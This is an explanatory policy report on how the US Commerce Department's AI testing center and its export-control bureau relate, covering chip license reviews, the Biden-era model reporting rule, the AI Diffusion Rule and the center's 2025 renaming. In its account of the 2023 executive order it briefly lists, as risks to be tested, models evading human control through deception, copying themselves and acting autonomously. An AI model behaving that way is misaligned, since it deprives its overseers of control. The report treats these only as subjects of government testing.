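# The Center for AI Standards and Innovation: AI Testing and Export Controls in the US Commerce Department

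## The testing center and the export-control bureau

The US Department of Commerce contains both the federal government's main unit for testing AI models and the bureau that controls exports of AI chips. The testing unit, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency that has no power to regulate AI. The center began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and took its present name in autumn 2026. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI. The export bureau, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), writes and enforces the controls on dual-use items, which are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses.

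The center's staff measure what AI models can do, including Chinese models, but they cannot order a company to do anything. BIS officials can block a sale of chips worth billions of dollars, and to do that well they need some idea of what the buyer would build with the chips. Sharing a department might therefore give people who study AI risks a way to influence export decisions. It might also turn the center from a safety unit into one that tracks which country is ahead in AI. *Mission and Organization of the Department of Commerce* (2012) gives the department's historic mission as to "foster, promote, and develop the foreign and domestic commerce" of the country, which makes it a slightly odd home for an office that blocks exports.

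### What the center does

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists the six duties that make up the center's mandate, some of which concern American industry. The center helps the rest of NIST write security guidelines and voluntary standards. It also makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

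The center's staff also evaluate the capabilities of "U.S. and adversary SI systems", follow the adoption of foreign systems and assess the state of international competition. They look for security holes and foreign influence in adversaries' models, including backdoors, which are hidden behaviors planted in a model. NIST does not define "adversary" in its list of these duties, but the news item below the list is an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The center also represents US interests abroad against what NIST considers burdensome regulation of American technology.

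The last duty is to coordinate with other agencies. NIST names the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the intelligence agencies. It does not name BIS, and the word "export" does not appear in the mandate. This may mean little, since the list is open-ended and every agency on it is outside Commerce. Perhaps nobody thought a sister bureau needed naming. The stated purpose of the coordination, to develop evaluation methods and carry out evaluations, seems more telling. Nothing in the mandate requires the center to advise decision-makers or requires them to consult it.

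### What BIS controls

BIS draws its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The section *Authority of the President* directs the President to control items under US jurisdiction when they are exported, reexported from one foreign country to another or transferred within a foreign country. The Secretary of Commerce carries out these controls on the President's behalf, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the heads of other agencies "as appropriate". The statute already covers competitiveness, since one of its requirements is to maintain US leadership in science, technology and manufacturing. BIS implements the Act through the Export Administration Regulations, which contain the lists of controlled items, the licensing procedure and the penalties.

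The basic tool of export control is the export license, a permission from BIS to send a controlled item abroad or release controlled technology to a foreign person. Whether an exporter needs one depends on the item, its destination, who will use it and for what purpose.

BIS keeps the Entity List, a public list of foreign companies, institutions and people that the government considers dangerous. Exporters need a license to send them items that often wouldn't require one for other customers, and BIS generally starts from a presumption of refusal. In February 2026, according to BIS's *News and Updates*, the equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay a penalty of about $252 million for sending chipmaking machines through its Korean subsidiary to a listed Chinese company. The machines were worth about $126 million, and the law caps the penalty at twice the value of the transaction.

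The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the list. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, its members come from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury. They add a name by majority vote and need unanimity to remove one. BIS says that any member agency may propose a change. Under a 2008 BIS rule, the committee can list an entity if "articulable facts" show that it has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a risk of doing so. The activity need not involve American goods. If the center reported a deliberate backdoor in a Chinese model, its report could therefore, in principle, count as evidence for listing the developer. But NIST has no seat of its own on the committee, so the center would need a member agency to propose the listing.

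BIS can also impose a license requirement without publishing a rule, by telling one company in an is-informed letter that it needs a license for named items or activities. The act allows this by letting the Secretary inform people "individually by specific notice". BIS (2024) explains in guidance to industry that each letter sets out what it covers, how to apply and how officials will review applications. A company that ignores a letter faces the same administrative or criminal penalties as for breaking any other license requirement. BIS can issue the letters quickly and sometimes sends them before a public rule. It sent some to chip companies in 2022 before its October 7 controls on chip exports to China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending 'Is-Informed' Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023).

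BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, which trade lawyers call a "deemed export". A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is not a citizen, permanent resident, refugee or asylee. A company may therefore need a license before an engineer in California who is a foreign person can read a design file. The rule does not cover object code, the compiled form of a program that a machine runs. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release can be a spoken or written exchange, or letting someone inspect an item in a way that reveals the technology. Handing over a password or decryption key can also count if it causes the release.

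BIS can do most of this without public consultation. Congress exempted export-control functions from the usual requirements for notice, public comment and judicial review. Before amending the regulations, the President must notify two congressional committees and explain the reasons for the change. But BIS does not have to build a public file of the evidence behind a rule, so outsiders might never find out if the center supplied some of it.

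### Lines of authority

BIS and NIST have separate chains of command. The Under Secretary for Industry and Security heads BIS and, under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *DOO 10-16* (2022), holds nearly all of the Secretary's powers over export controls. The order does not mention NIST. It places an Office of Technology Evaluation inside BIS, so the bureau has its own technical staff and does not formally need to consult the center. The Under Secretary for Standards and Technology is NIST's director and oversees the center. On the U.S. Department of Commerce's organization chart, only the Deputy Secretary and the Secretary are above both under secretaries.

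This leaves the Secretary of Commerce with a lot of discretion. A Secretary who delegates a power normally keeps equal authority to use it, and in the case of BIS also keeps the right to give policy direction. The Secretary could ask for the center's view on every large chip sale at any time, with no new law, or could let the two branches work for years without exchanging a document.

BIS does not always write the rules it issues. In November 2026 it released a rule on remote access to advanced chips and said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the President's foreign policy and security staff. A good link between the center and BIS would matter less if other parts of the government were drafting the rules.

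### One chip license, from application to decision

Licensing has the most detailed written procedure of any part of the system, so it is the easiest place to see where a NIST unit could contribute. For example, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers sales to China of the H200, a powerful AI chip from Nvidia, and of similar chips. Before this January 2026 rule, officials presumed that they would deny license applications for such sales. They now review them case by case if the exporter meets certain conditions.

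For an American exporter to sell H200s to a cloud company in Shanghai, the chip must be under two technical limits. Its "total processing performance" must be under 21,000. This is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers in the calculation. An H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its total is about 15,800 (989 × 16). Its memory bandwidth must be under 6,500 gigabytes per second, and an H200 has 4,800.

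The exporter then has to certify a number of things. Among them:

- Supply in the United States is sufficient, and the sale will not delay orders from American customers.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what the exporter ships for use in the United States.
- The sale does not break the rules on military uses and users.
- The buyer will screen its own customers, so that forbidden parties cannot use the chips remotely.

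An independent laboratory must also test a sample of the chips in the United States before they are exported. BIS gave this job to private labs, which check hardware specifications. The center's expertise is closer to assessing what Chinese developers could achieve with the chips. Exporters do not have to certify this, but officials may consider it.

Once BIS registers the application, the review follows Executive Order 12981 and *Part 750*, the section of BIS's regulations that carries out the order. President Clinton signed the order in December 1995, and it appeared in the Federal Register as *Administration of Export Controls* (1995). BIS has nine days to check the application and, in a case like this one, refer it to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. (Both texts also name the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which became part of State in 1999.) Each department has 30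 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that recommends denial must cite a basis in law and regulation, and one that misses the deadline counts as having no objection.

If the departments disagree, the case goes up a ladder of committees:

| Stage | Who decides | Days allowed | How a NIST unit could take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | BIS | 9 | BIS may consult it |
| Department review | State, Defense and Energy make recommendations | 30 | If BIS refers the application to it, or a reviewing department asks for its view |
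| Operating Committee | The committee's chair, a Commerce civil servant | 14, then 5 to appeal | By invitation, without a vote |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote of assistant secretaries | 11, then 5 to appeal | By invitation, at assistant secretary level |
| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote of department heads | 11, then 5 to appeal | By invitation to agency heads, or through the Secretary of Commerce |
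| President | The President | No limit given | No set route |

The limits add up to 90 days, by which time BIS must resolve an application or refer it to the President. The count often pauses, for instance while an exporter supplies more information.

Few cases get this far. Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the Operating Committee from 2015 to June 2021, described its work in a 2021 article for Bass, Berry & Sims, *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee*. Kim writes that traditionally about 1% of applications reached that committee, and 5% to 10% of its decisions went on to the advisory committee. Out of 10,000 applications, about 100 would reach the first committee and five to ten the second. Kim also writes that the committees invite NIST to take part when the issue calls for it, but that NIST does not vote or make formal recommendations. The article predates the center, so it describes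 the role NIST's scientists already had, and neither the executive order nor Part 750 gives the center a better one.

The regulations let BIS consult any agency about any application. They also provide for four expert groups that can advise the reviewing departments. These groups cover missiles, nuclear exports, chemical and biological weapons, and remote-sensing spacecraft, but not AI.

Being in the same department as BIS may even be a disadvantage for the center. Commerce has one vote on the advisory committee, and a BIS official casts it. Scientists at a national laboratory can try to influence the Department of Energy's recommendation, which counts separately. The center's staff have to persuade BIS, reach the Secretary, or find an ally in another department. Defense and Energy seem the most likely allies, since the center already has instructions to work with them.

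A department with a formal role in the license review can apparently slow down a sale that the President has already endorsed, but the center has no comparable power. In December 2025, after President Trump had publicly said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, Commerce sent the first applications to State, Energy and Defense for review, according to a Reuters story carried by The Standard, *US launches review of advanced Nvidia AI chip sales to China*. Nearly two months after Trump's announcement, the sales were still held up. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chip Sales to China Held Up by US State Department* relayed a Financial Times report that Commerce had finished its own analysis but a national security review was still pending.

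### Four signs of voice

An office with no formal role in a decision can still influence it if the right official consults the office before deciding. "Voice" here means influence on a decision, whether formal or informal, and it has four signs.

The most visible is a formal role, in which a law, rule, order or written agreement gives the center a seat, a vote or a duty to advise. The center currently has none of these in export licensing, though it could be invited to take part.

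A request for evidence counts as beforehand if officials ask the center for a test or an opinion before they decide. The date matters because a report that arrives after the decision cannot have influenced it, though it may help officials defend it.

Officials sometimes cite the center's evidence in a rule, a letter or a public explanation of a decision. These citations are easy to check, but they don't prove that the evidence influenced the decision, because officials also cite technical reports to support choices they have already made.

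The strongest sign that the center's testing influences export controls is a decision that changed because of the test evidence. Showing this requires some knowledge of what officials would otherwise have done, which could come from a draft, testimony or a reversal soon after a test result. Such proof is rare for any advisory body.

License reviews are confidential, and even the applicant does not learn the details of what each department argued. A lack of public evidence that BIS consulted the center on a license is therefore weak evidence that it did not. A published rule comes with several pages of reasons, so if the center's findings were relevant and BIS left them out, the omission is stronger evidence that BIS did not consult the center.

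## The first links between testing and export controls, 2023 to January 2025

The Biden administration first linked AI testing to the export bureau through a reporting requirement that had little to do with exports. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, directed the Secretary of Commerce to have NIST produce guidelines for testing AI models. It also directed the Secretary to require companies building the most powerful models to report their test results to the government. Commerce assigned BIS, the bureau that licenses chip exports, to collect these reports, so BIS would receive safety results from tests that NIST had helped to design.

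### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

Section 4.2 of the order placed the duty on any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". This meant a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that performed well at seriously dangerous tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

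A company can't be sure before training whether its model will fit that description. Biden therefore set interim thresholds based on computing power, which the Secretary could later change. Companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Anyone with a computing cluster that could perform 10^20 operations per second also had to report it, if its machines were in one data center and linked by fast connections. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days, though real training runs are slower. It would need about 101,000 Nvidia H200 chips, counting 16-bit operations.

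Developers had to report their training plans and how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, the learned parameters needed to run a copy, and how they protected those weights. Finally, they had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for a model's flaws and dangerous abilities.

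NIST was involved only in red-teaming. Companies were to report how their models did in tests "based on guidance developed by NIST". NIST had 270 days to write the guidance, until late July 2024, but Commerce had only 90 days to start requiring reports. Until the guidance was ready, the order required companies to report any tests they had already run on four subjects: biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and whether a model could copy itself.

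Common guidance could have made companies' results comparable, which might have helped BIS judge which models were too dangerous to send abroad. That use is an inference, because section 4.2 did not direct Commerce to consider the results in export decisions, or direct the office collecting them to share them with NIST.

The same section contained a second duty that was much closer to an export control. Biden told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model that could help with malicious hacking. The interim threshold was again 10^26 operations. The cloud reports would have covered the customer's identity and the existence of the training run, and NIST's testers had no part in them.

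### BIS's reporting rule

On January 26, 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September it proposed to make the reporting permanent, in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters* (2024).

BIS relied on the Defense Production Act rather than export-control law. The Act lets the President require companies to hand over information about whether American industry can supply the country's defense. The contact BIS gave for questions worked in its office for strategic industries, which studies the defense supply base. Because of this legal basis, BIS justified its questions about safety in terms of defense. It argued that makers of military equipment would want to build AI models into their products, so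 the government needed to know whether the models were reliable and hard to hack. It also argued that the government needed to prepare the defense industry for adversaries who used such models to develop weapons.

BIS added that the Act treats the international competitiveness of American industry as part of national defense, and said the reports would inform policy decisions about competitiveness. The Biden administration was therefore collecting safety results partly for competitive reasons well before the Trump administration added competition to the testing center's mandate. Those reasons would have been hard to avoid under this law, and may reflect the powers Commerce had available more than officials' priorities.

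Under the proposed rule, a company planning in April to start a training run of more than 10^26 operations in August would have to email BIS by April 15. BIS would send it questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to supply any missing information and seven days to clarify anything BIS found unclear. Notices would be due every quarter and cover plans for the next six months. A company that stopped such work would still have to confirm, for seven quarters in a row, that it had nothing to report.

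In its rule, BIS added a fourth subject to Biden's list, a catch-all for other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security. It also left out Biden's reference to NIST. Companies would report the results of "relevant AI red-team testing", with no mention of whose guidance the tests should follow, and neither NIST nor the AI Safety Institute appears anywhere in the rule.

BIS may have had practical reasons for leaving NIST's testing methods out of the proposed rule. NIST's guidelines on the misuse of powerful models, published in July 2024, were still a draft, and an agency can't easily write another agency's draft into a regulation. BIS would also have written the questions for companies itself, so it could have asked about NIST's methods later. Still, the proposed rule would have let each company report tests of its own design. The Defense Production Act also restricts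 disclosure of the companies' answers, and BIS did not explain whether NIST's staff could read them.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and that reporting would take new respondents about 5,000 hours a year in total. It asked for comments on how often companies should report, how it should store the sensitive data, and where to set the thresholds.

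The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to using computing power to decide which models the rule should cover (Omaar 2024, *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*). The general problem with such thresholds is that two models trained with the same number of operations can differ a lot in what they can do. The case for them is mostly practical, since a company knows its computing budget before it starts training, when there is no model to test yet. Computing power seems a reasonable way to decide who has to report, but a much weaker way to decide which models are dangerous, a question that testing could help answer.

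### The AI Safety Institute

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute on November 1, 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, as governments met in Britain for the first international summit on AI safety. Congress had not passed a law creating the institute. In February 2024 Commerce named Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, as its first director.

In August 2024 the Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models for testing before and after their public release. The agreements also covered joint research on measuring and reducing risks, and the Institute planned to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. The Institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, and published the results in November and December. The tests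 covered abilities in biology, hacking and software development.

By the end of 2024, BIS could compel companies to answer questions but did not test models. The Institute tested models, but only with the companies' consent. The two arrangements might have worked well together, because BIS could have used the Institute's test results to decide what to ask, and the Institute could have learned from compulsory reports about models that developers had not volunteered.

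Biden's national security memorandum of October 24, 2024 strengthened the Institute's position without connecting it to BIS. It made the Institute the government's main contact with AI companies for voluntary testing and directed it to seek, within 180 days, to test at least two frontier models before their release. The Institute was to report its findings to the President through the national security adviser, a channel arguably more valuable than a link to BIS.

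The following month the Institute set up and chaired a task force called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). Its first members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. Ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories also took part. Commerce did not list BIS among the members, but TRAINS put the Institute in regular contact with Defense and Energy, its most likely allies in license reviews.

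### The AI Diffusion Rule

A week before Biden left office, BIS gave the Institute a role in export controls through *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS wanted to keep the largest chip clusters and the most advanced models in places where theft or diversion to China was unlikely. In the bureau's press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), national security adviser Jake Sullivan spoke of a responsibility to "preserve and extend American AI leadership".

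The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of it. It required a license to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions by country. Companies based in 18 allied countries and territories, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could generally buy chips without a license if they certified that they would meet certain conditions. BIS kept its presumption of denial for license applications involving China and other countries under US arms embargoes.

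Most of the world fell between these groups and received allocations. BIS measured them in total processing performance, the same measure of chip speed it uses in licensing. Each country could have 790 million units for 2025 to 2027, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* put at roughly 50,000 high-end chips. BIS would presume approval until a country reached its allocation and would refuse applications after that. The main limits, converted into H200s at about 15,800 units each, were:

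| Who could receive the chips | Limit, in units of processing performance | Approximate number of H200s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer, in small orders, per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| One country whose government gave security assurances | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One approved data-center company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
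| The same company, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

The limits for approved data-center companies depended on a forecast of AI progress. BIS estimated how large a cluster the most advanced models would need over the next three years, and set the limits about 12 months, or one generation, behind that estimate. Such forecasting is close to the Institute's field, but BIS did not say who made the estimate. BIS planned to review the limits every year with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense.

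The rule also controlled model weights for the first time. It required a license to export the weights of any model trained with 10^26 operations or more, unless the developer had published the weights. BIS reasoned that a thief who copied the weights even once could spread them anywhere and more easily strip out the model's safeguards. It would deny license applications by default when the buyer was based outside the United States and the 18 allies. Companies based in the United States or those allies could move weights without a license if they stored them securely, except to China and other embargoed destinations. Foreign customers could still use American models over the internet. In June 2026 the government again tried to control models themselves, with an export order on Anthropic's models.

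BIS did not control open-weight models because it judged that, for the time being, their benefits outweighed their risks. If anyone could download a strong open model, requiring licenses for weaker closed ones would burden their developers without protecting anything. BIS therefore exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, and wrote that the AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy would determine which models qualified.

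The exemption's cutoff would have moved with the capability of the best published model. It would have been set by identifying that model, using a combination of widely used benchmarks, and estimating how many operations it takes to train a closed model of equal ability. Any closed model trained with fewer operations would have been exempt from the control. For example, if the estimate were 3 × 10^26, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would be over the rule's basic threshold, but its developer could export the weights without a license under this control.

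A developer could classify its own model, relying on guidance from BIS or on a technical opinion from the Institute and the Energy Department, or it could ask BIS for a classification. BIS kept the formal decision, but the Institute would have helped determine which models were controlled. By the four signs of voice, this is a formal and fairly important role.

The Institute's role would still have been narrow. It would have compared models' general abilities, not judged whether a particular model was safe to export, and its findings could have relaxed the control but not tightened it. BIS did not limit the comparison to American models, so a strong open-weight release from a Chinese company could have freed American closed models from the license requirement. In that case, the Institute would have compared foreign models with American ones, much as the center does now, but for a different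 purpose.

At first the exemption would probably have made no difference. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and believed that developers of closed models got more capability from the same amount of computing. A closed model over the threshold was therefore likely to outperform every open-weight model.

There is less sign that the Institute's evidence influenced the rule itself. BIS wrote that technical experts from across the government had helped it choose computing power as a stand-in for a model's ability, and those experts may have included the Institute's. BIS cited the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment and a Homeland Security report on weapons of mass destruction when explaining the dangers of AI. It cited a report by another Commerce agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, when discussing open models.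 It did not cite the Institute's tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1, although the Institute had published them in the previous two months. BIS had been working on the rule for about a year by then, so the results may have come too late.

### What was working when Trump revoked the order

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, before BIS had finished its reporting rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* identifies the revoking order as Executive Order 14148. The Defense Production Act still let the government collect the information, but BIS had taken most of the rule's contents from Executive Order 14110 and cited that order as part of the rule's legal authority.

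By then, only one part of the reporting system had operated, the survey of January 2024. Companies answered it, so BIS, the export bureau, received safety information at least once. But they answered before NIST had published even its draft guidelines, so their answers could not have followed them. Biden's plan for companies to run tests using NIST's guidance and report the results to Commerce had not been carried out.

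The Institute's own work did not depend on the revoked order. It had tested two models under its agreements, and TRAINS had been running for two months. Neither the testing nor TRAINS required the Institute to send anything to BIS.

The Diffusion Rule also outlasted the order because BIS had issued it under export-control law, but only briefly. On May 13, 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* describes how the bureau told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement. BIS (2025) then listed the rule in the government's regulatory agenda under a new title beginning with "Rescinding".

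The control on model weights stayed in the regulations long after its end was announced. In August 2026 the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still included the exception for allied countries, with its reference to controlled model weights. But the control never took effect in practice, so no developer had to show that its model was weak enough to export freely, and none needed the Institute's opinion.

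## The Safety Institute becomes CAISI, 2025

The AI Safety Institute survived Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110, as Fortune (2025) noted a month later, but the new administration could still rename or close it. Closure looked quite likely that winter. On June 3, 2025, Commerce announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

### Staff cuts and the word "safety"

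Elizabeth Kelly, the Institute's first director, left on February 5, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025). The next week, governments met in Paris for a summit on AI. Axios (2025) reported that the Institute's staff were not invited, and Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety."

Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported on February 19 that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people, about one in seven of its employees. They included 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half of the staff running the government's program to revive American chipmaking. Axios described the Institute as "gutted." The administration was targeting probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires and much easier to fire than other civil servants. Nearly everyone at the Institute was a recent hire. Axios could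 not tell whether officials objected to the Institute's subject or wanted quick savings.

A former senior Commerce official told Axios that losing sight of the most powerful models would be dangerous in the long run. The official added that the cuts would hurt Howard Lutnick, the new Secretary of Commerce, who wanted "a seat at the table" on AI. If that is right, the testing staff gave the Secretary influence, which would be some reason to listen to them.

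The cuts turned out much smaller. Axios (2025) found that NIST fired 73 probationary employees on March 3, of whom 42 worked in the chipmaking offices and none were technical staff. The policy analyst Dean Ball wrote that month that the threat to the Institute "did not come to fruition." He explained in *On the US AI Safety Institute* that the government's personnel office had by then amended its memo to clarify that it was not ordering agencies to fire probationary staff. So the reports of a gutted Institute described a plan that NIST mostly didn't carry out. But neither Axios nor Ball counted the Institute's staff before and after, and people may have left on their own.

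Meanwhile, NIST was removing the word "safety" from its documents. *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a Wired story republished by EMEA Tribune, describes a new agreement for the outside scientists who worked with the Institute. NIST had removed "AI safety," "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. It had also removed work on labeling synthetic content, and it now asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias" and economic competitiveness. In May 2026, NIST also removed "safety" from the name of the consortium these scientists belonged to.

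Removing "safety" from the Institute's name did not necessarily mean ending its safety work. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had said in early February that he would reintroduce a bill to rename it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, and an earlier renaming bill had support from both parties. Britain removed "safety" from its institute's name after the Paris summit. Lutnick still used the word in public. At an awards ceremony on May 27, he said that people wanted somewhere to go to ask, "Is this a safe model?", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He then promised not to regulate AI.

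### Lutnick's statement of June 3

A week later Lutnick announced that the Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) uses "safety" only in the Institute's old name. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and said such standards would no longer limit innovators.

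Lutnick's description is a strange one for an office whose testing was voluntary. Ball, a critic of Biden's AI policy, had already addressed the censorship charge in March. Ball knew of no Institute document that pushed a progressive social agenda and thought critics were confusing the Institute with the rest of NIST, which did publish on bias and misinformation. Lutnick seems to have been complaining about Biden's policy in general.

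The announcement's practical content was a list of six duties nearly identical to the center's present mandate. The announcement then said that CAISI would stay in NIST and "regularly collaborate and coordinate" with other parts of the Commerce Department, "including BIS."

Lutnick's statement is the only 2025 document on the center's new role that connects it with BIS. The statement did not say what the two would coordinate on. It gave CAISI no formal role in license reviews and did not require BIS to consult the center. It came three weeks after BIS announced that it was ending the AI Diffusion Rule, and with it the Institute's role in controls on model weights.

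### The old and new mandates

Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (October 2024) describes the Institute's earlier duties most fully. The table compares them with Lutnick's list.

| Subject | AI Safety Institute, October 2024 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with industry | Government's main contact for voluntary testing | Industry's main contact for testing and joint research |
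| When to test | Before and after a model's release | Not stated |
| Dangers named | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, system autonomy | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons |
| Rights and social harms | Privacy, discrimination, free expression, harassment, impersonation | None |
| Guidance | How to test for and manage risks to safety, security and trustworthiness | How to measure and improve security; help with voluntary standards |
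| General abilities | Benchmarks for science, mathematics, coding and reasoning | Comparison of US and adversary systems |
| Foreign AI | No specific duty | Adoption of foreign systems, state of competition, backdoors, foreign influence |
| Reports | At least one a year to the President | None |
| Foreign governments | No specific duty | Resist burdensome regulation; secure US dominance of AI standards |

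The core testing work continued. Agreements with developers stayed voluntary, the tests stayed unclassified, and three of the four named dangers carried over. The fourth, system autonomy, covered models that could carry out malicious acts without human direction or build other dangerous models. Lutnick introduces his three dangers with "such as," so his list doesn't rule out testing for autonomy. But he also tells CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks," and a skeptical official could cite that phrase to oppose work on dangers that no model has yet shown.

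Lutnick's statement omits two duties that Biden had given the Institute. The omissions matter more for the center's influence than for its research. One duty was to report to the President at least once a year on what the tests had found, whether developers needed to reduce the risks and how good the testing methods were. The first report was due by July 21, 2025. The other was to act as the office that would warn developers if any agency found that their models could seriously harm public safety. The statement doesn't cancel either duty, and a Secretary cannot revoke a President's memorandum, so both may have remained in force on paper.

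Nearly all the added duties concern other countries. Biden's officials had cared about competition too, but the same memorandum assigned the President's economic adviser to assess America's competitive position and the intelligence agencies to study foreign intelligence threats. Lutnick gave similar work to the people who tested models. This also brought the center's work closer to export controls, since a safety test of an American model is of little use to a licensing officer.

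### What the AI Action Plan gave to each body

Three days after taking office, Trump had ordered a national plan for AI. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the plan's authors were the President's science adviser Michael Kratsios, the AI adviser David Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Ball, who had argued in March for keeping the Institute and increasing its budget, joined the White House and became the plan's main staff writer, as 80,000 Hours notes.

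The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) came out on July 23. It is a list of recommended actions for federal agencies, and 17 of them name CAISI. One appears twice, which leaves 16:

| Action | CAISI's part |
|---|---|
| Test the most advanced models for national security risks, together with their developers | Leads |
| Assess adversaries' models for security holes, backdoors and foreign influence, and compare capabilities and adoption | Leads |
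| Study Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship | Leads, on behalf of Commerce |
| Hold meetings at least twice a year on how to build evaluations | Hosts |
| Build and update evaluations for national security (listed twice) | Works with security agencies and research institutions |
| Help American developers protect their work from hackers and insiders | Leads jointly with Defense, Homeland Security and intelligence agencies |
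| Write technical standards for high-security AI data centers | Leads jointly, as part of NIST, with Defense, intelligence agencies and the National Security Council |
| Publish guidelines for agencies that run their own evaluations | Contributes as part of NIST |
| Add AI to the standards and practices of incident response teams | Contributes as part of NIST |
| Collect and share intelligence on advanced foreign AI projects | Works with intelligence agencies, Energy and White House offices |
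| Develop methods for understanding, controlling and hardening AI systems | Works with the Pentagon's research agency, which leads, and the National Science Foundation |
| Organize a hackathon to find flaws in AI systems | Works with four other agencies and universities |
| Set up a center for sharing information on AI security threats | Works with Homeland Security, which leads, and the National Cyber Director |
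| Publish a standard on AI assurance for the intelligence agencies | Advises the Director of National Intelligence |
| Revise the government's playbooks for cyber incidents | Advises agencies' security officers |
| Recruit leading AI researchers | Hires, along with other agencies |

BIS does not get a single action by name. The White House gave the work on chip controls to Commerce as a whole, and the bureau comes up once, when the plan calls for more checks on chip buyers in countries where BIS has no export control officer. In practice most of the following would fall to BIS:

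- Explore, with two White House offices and industry, using location checks built into advanced chips to keep them out of countries of concern.
- Start a new effort with intelligence officials to enforce chip controls worldwide, which includes following new developments in chips and watching for diversion.
- Write new controls on the component subsystems of chipmaking machines, many of which were uncontrolled.
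- Develop measures with the State Department to protect sensitive technology, and share information about them.
- Support a State Department plan to bring allies' export controls into line with American ones.
- Work with the Defense Department to get allies to adopt US controls and to stop adversaries from supplying or buying into their defense industries.

The plan also calls for wider agreements among groups of countries on export controls, without naming an agency to pursue them.

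No action ties CAISI to BIS or to export controls. The closest is the action on foreign AI projects. The National Security Council and the White House science office would receive intelligence on those projects, and both also had a part in the chip-location work, so CAISI's findings could reach chip policy through the White House. The enforcement effort does not include CAISI either, though it is a more obvious place for a link. There, the White House paired Commerce with intelligence officials, limited the technical monitoring to chips, and did not ask anyone to assess what a buyer could build with them.

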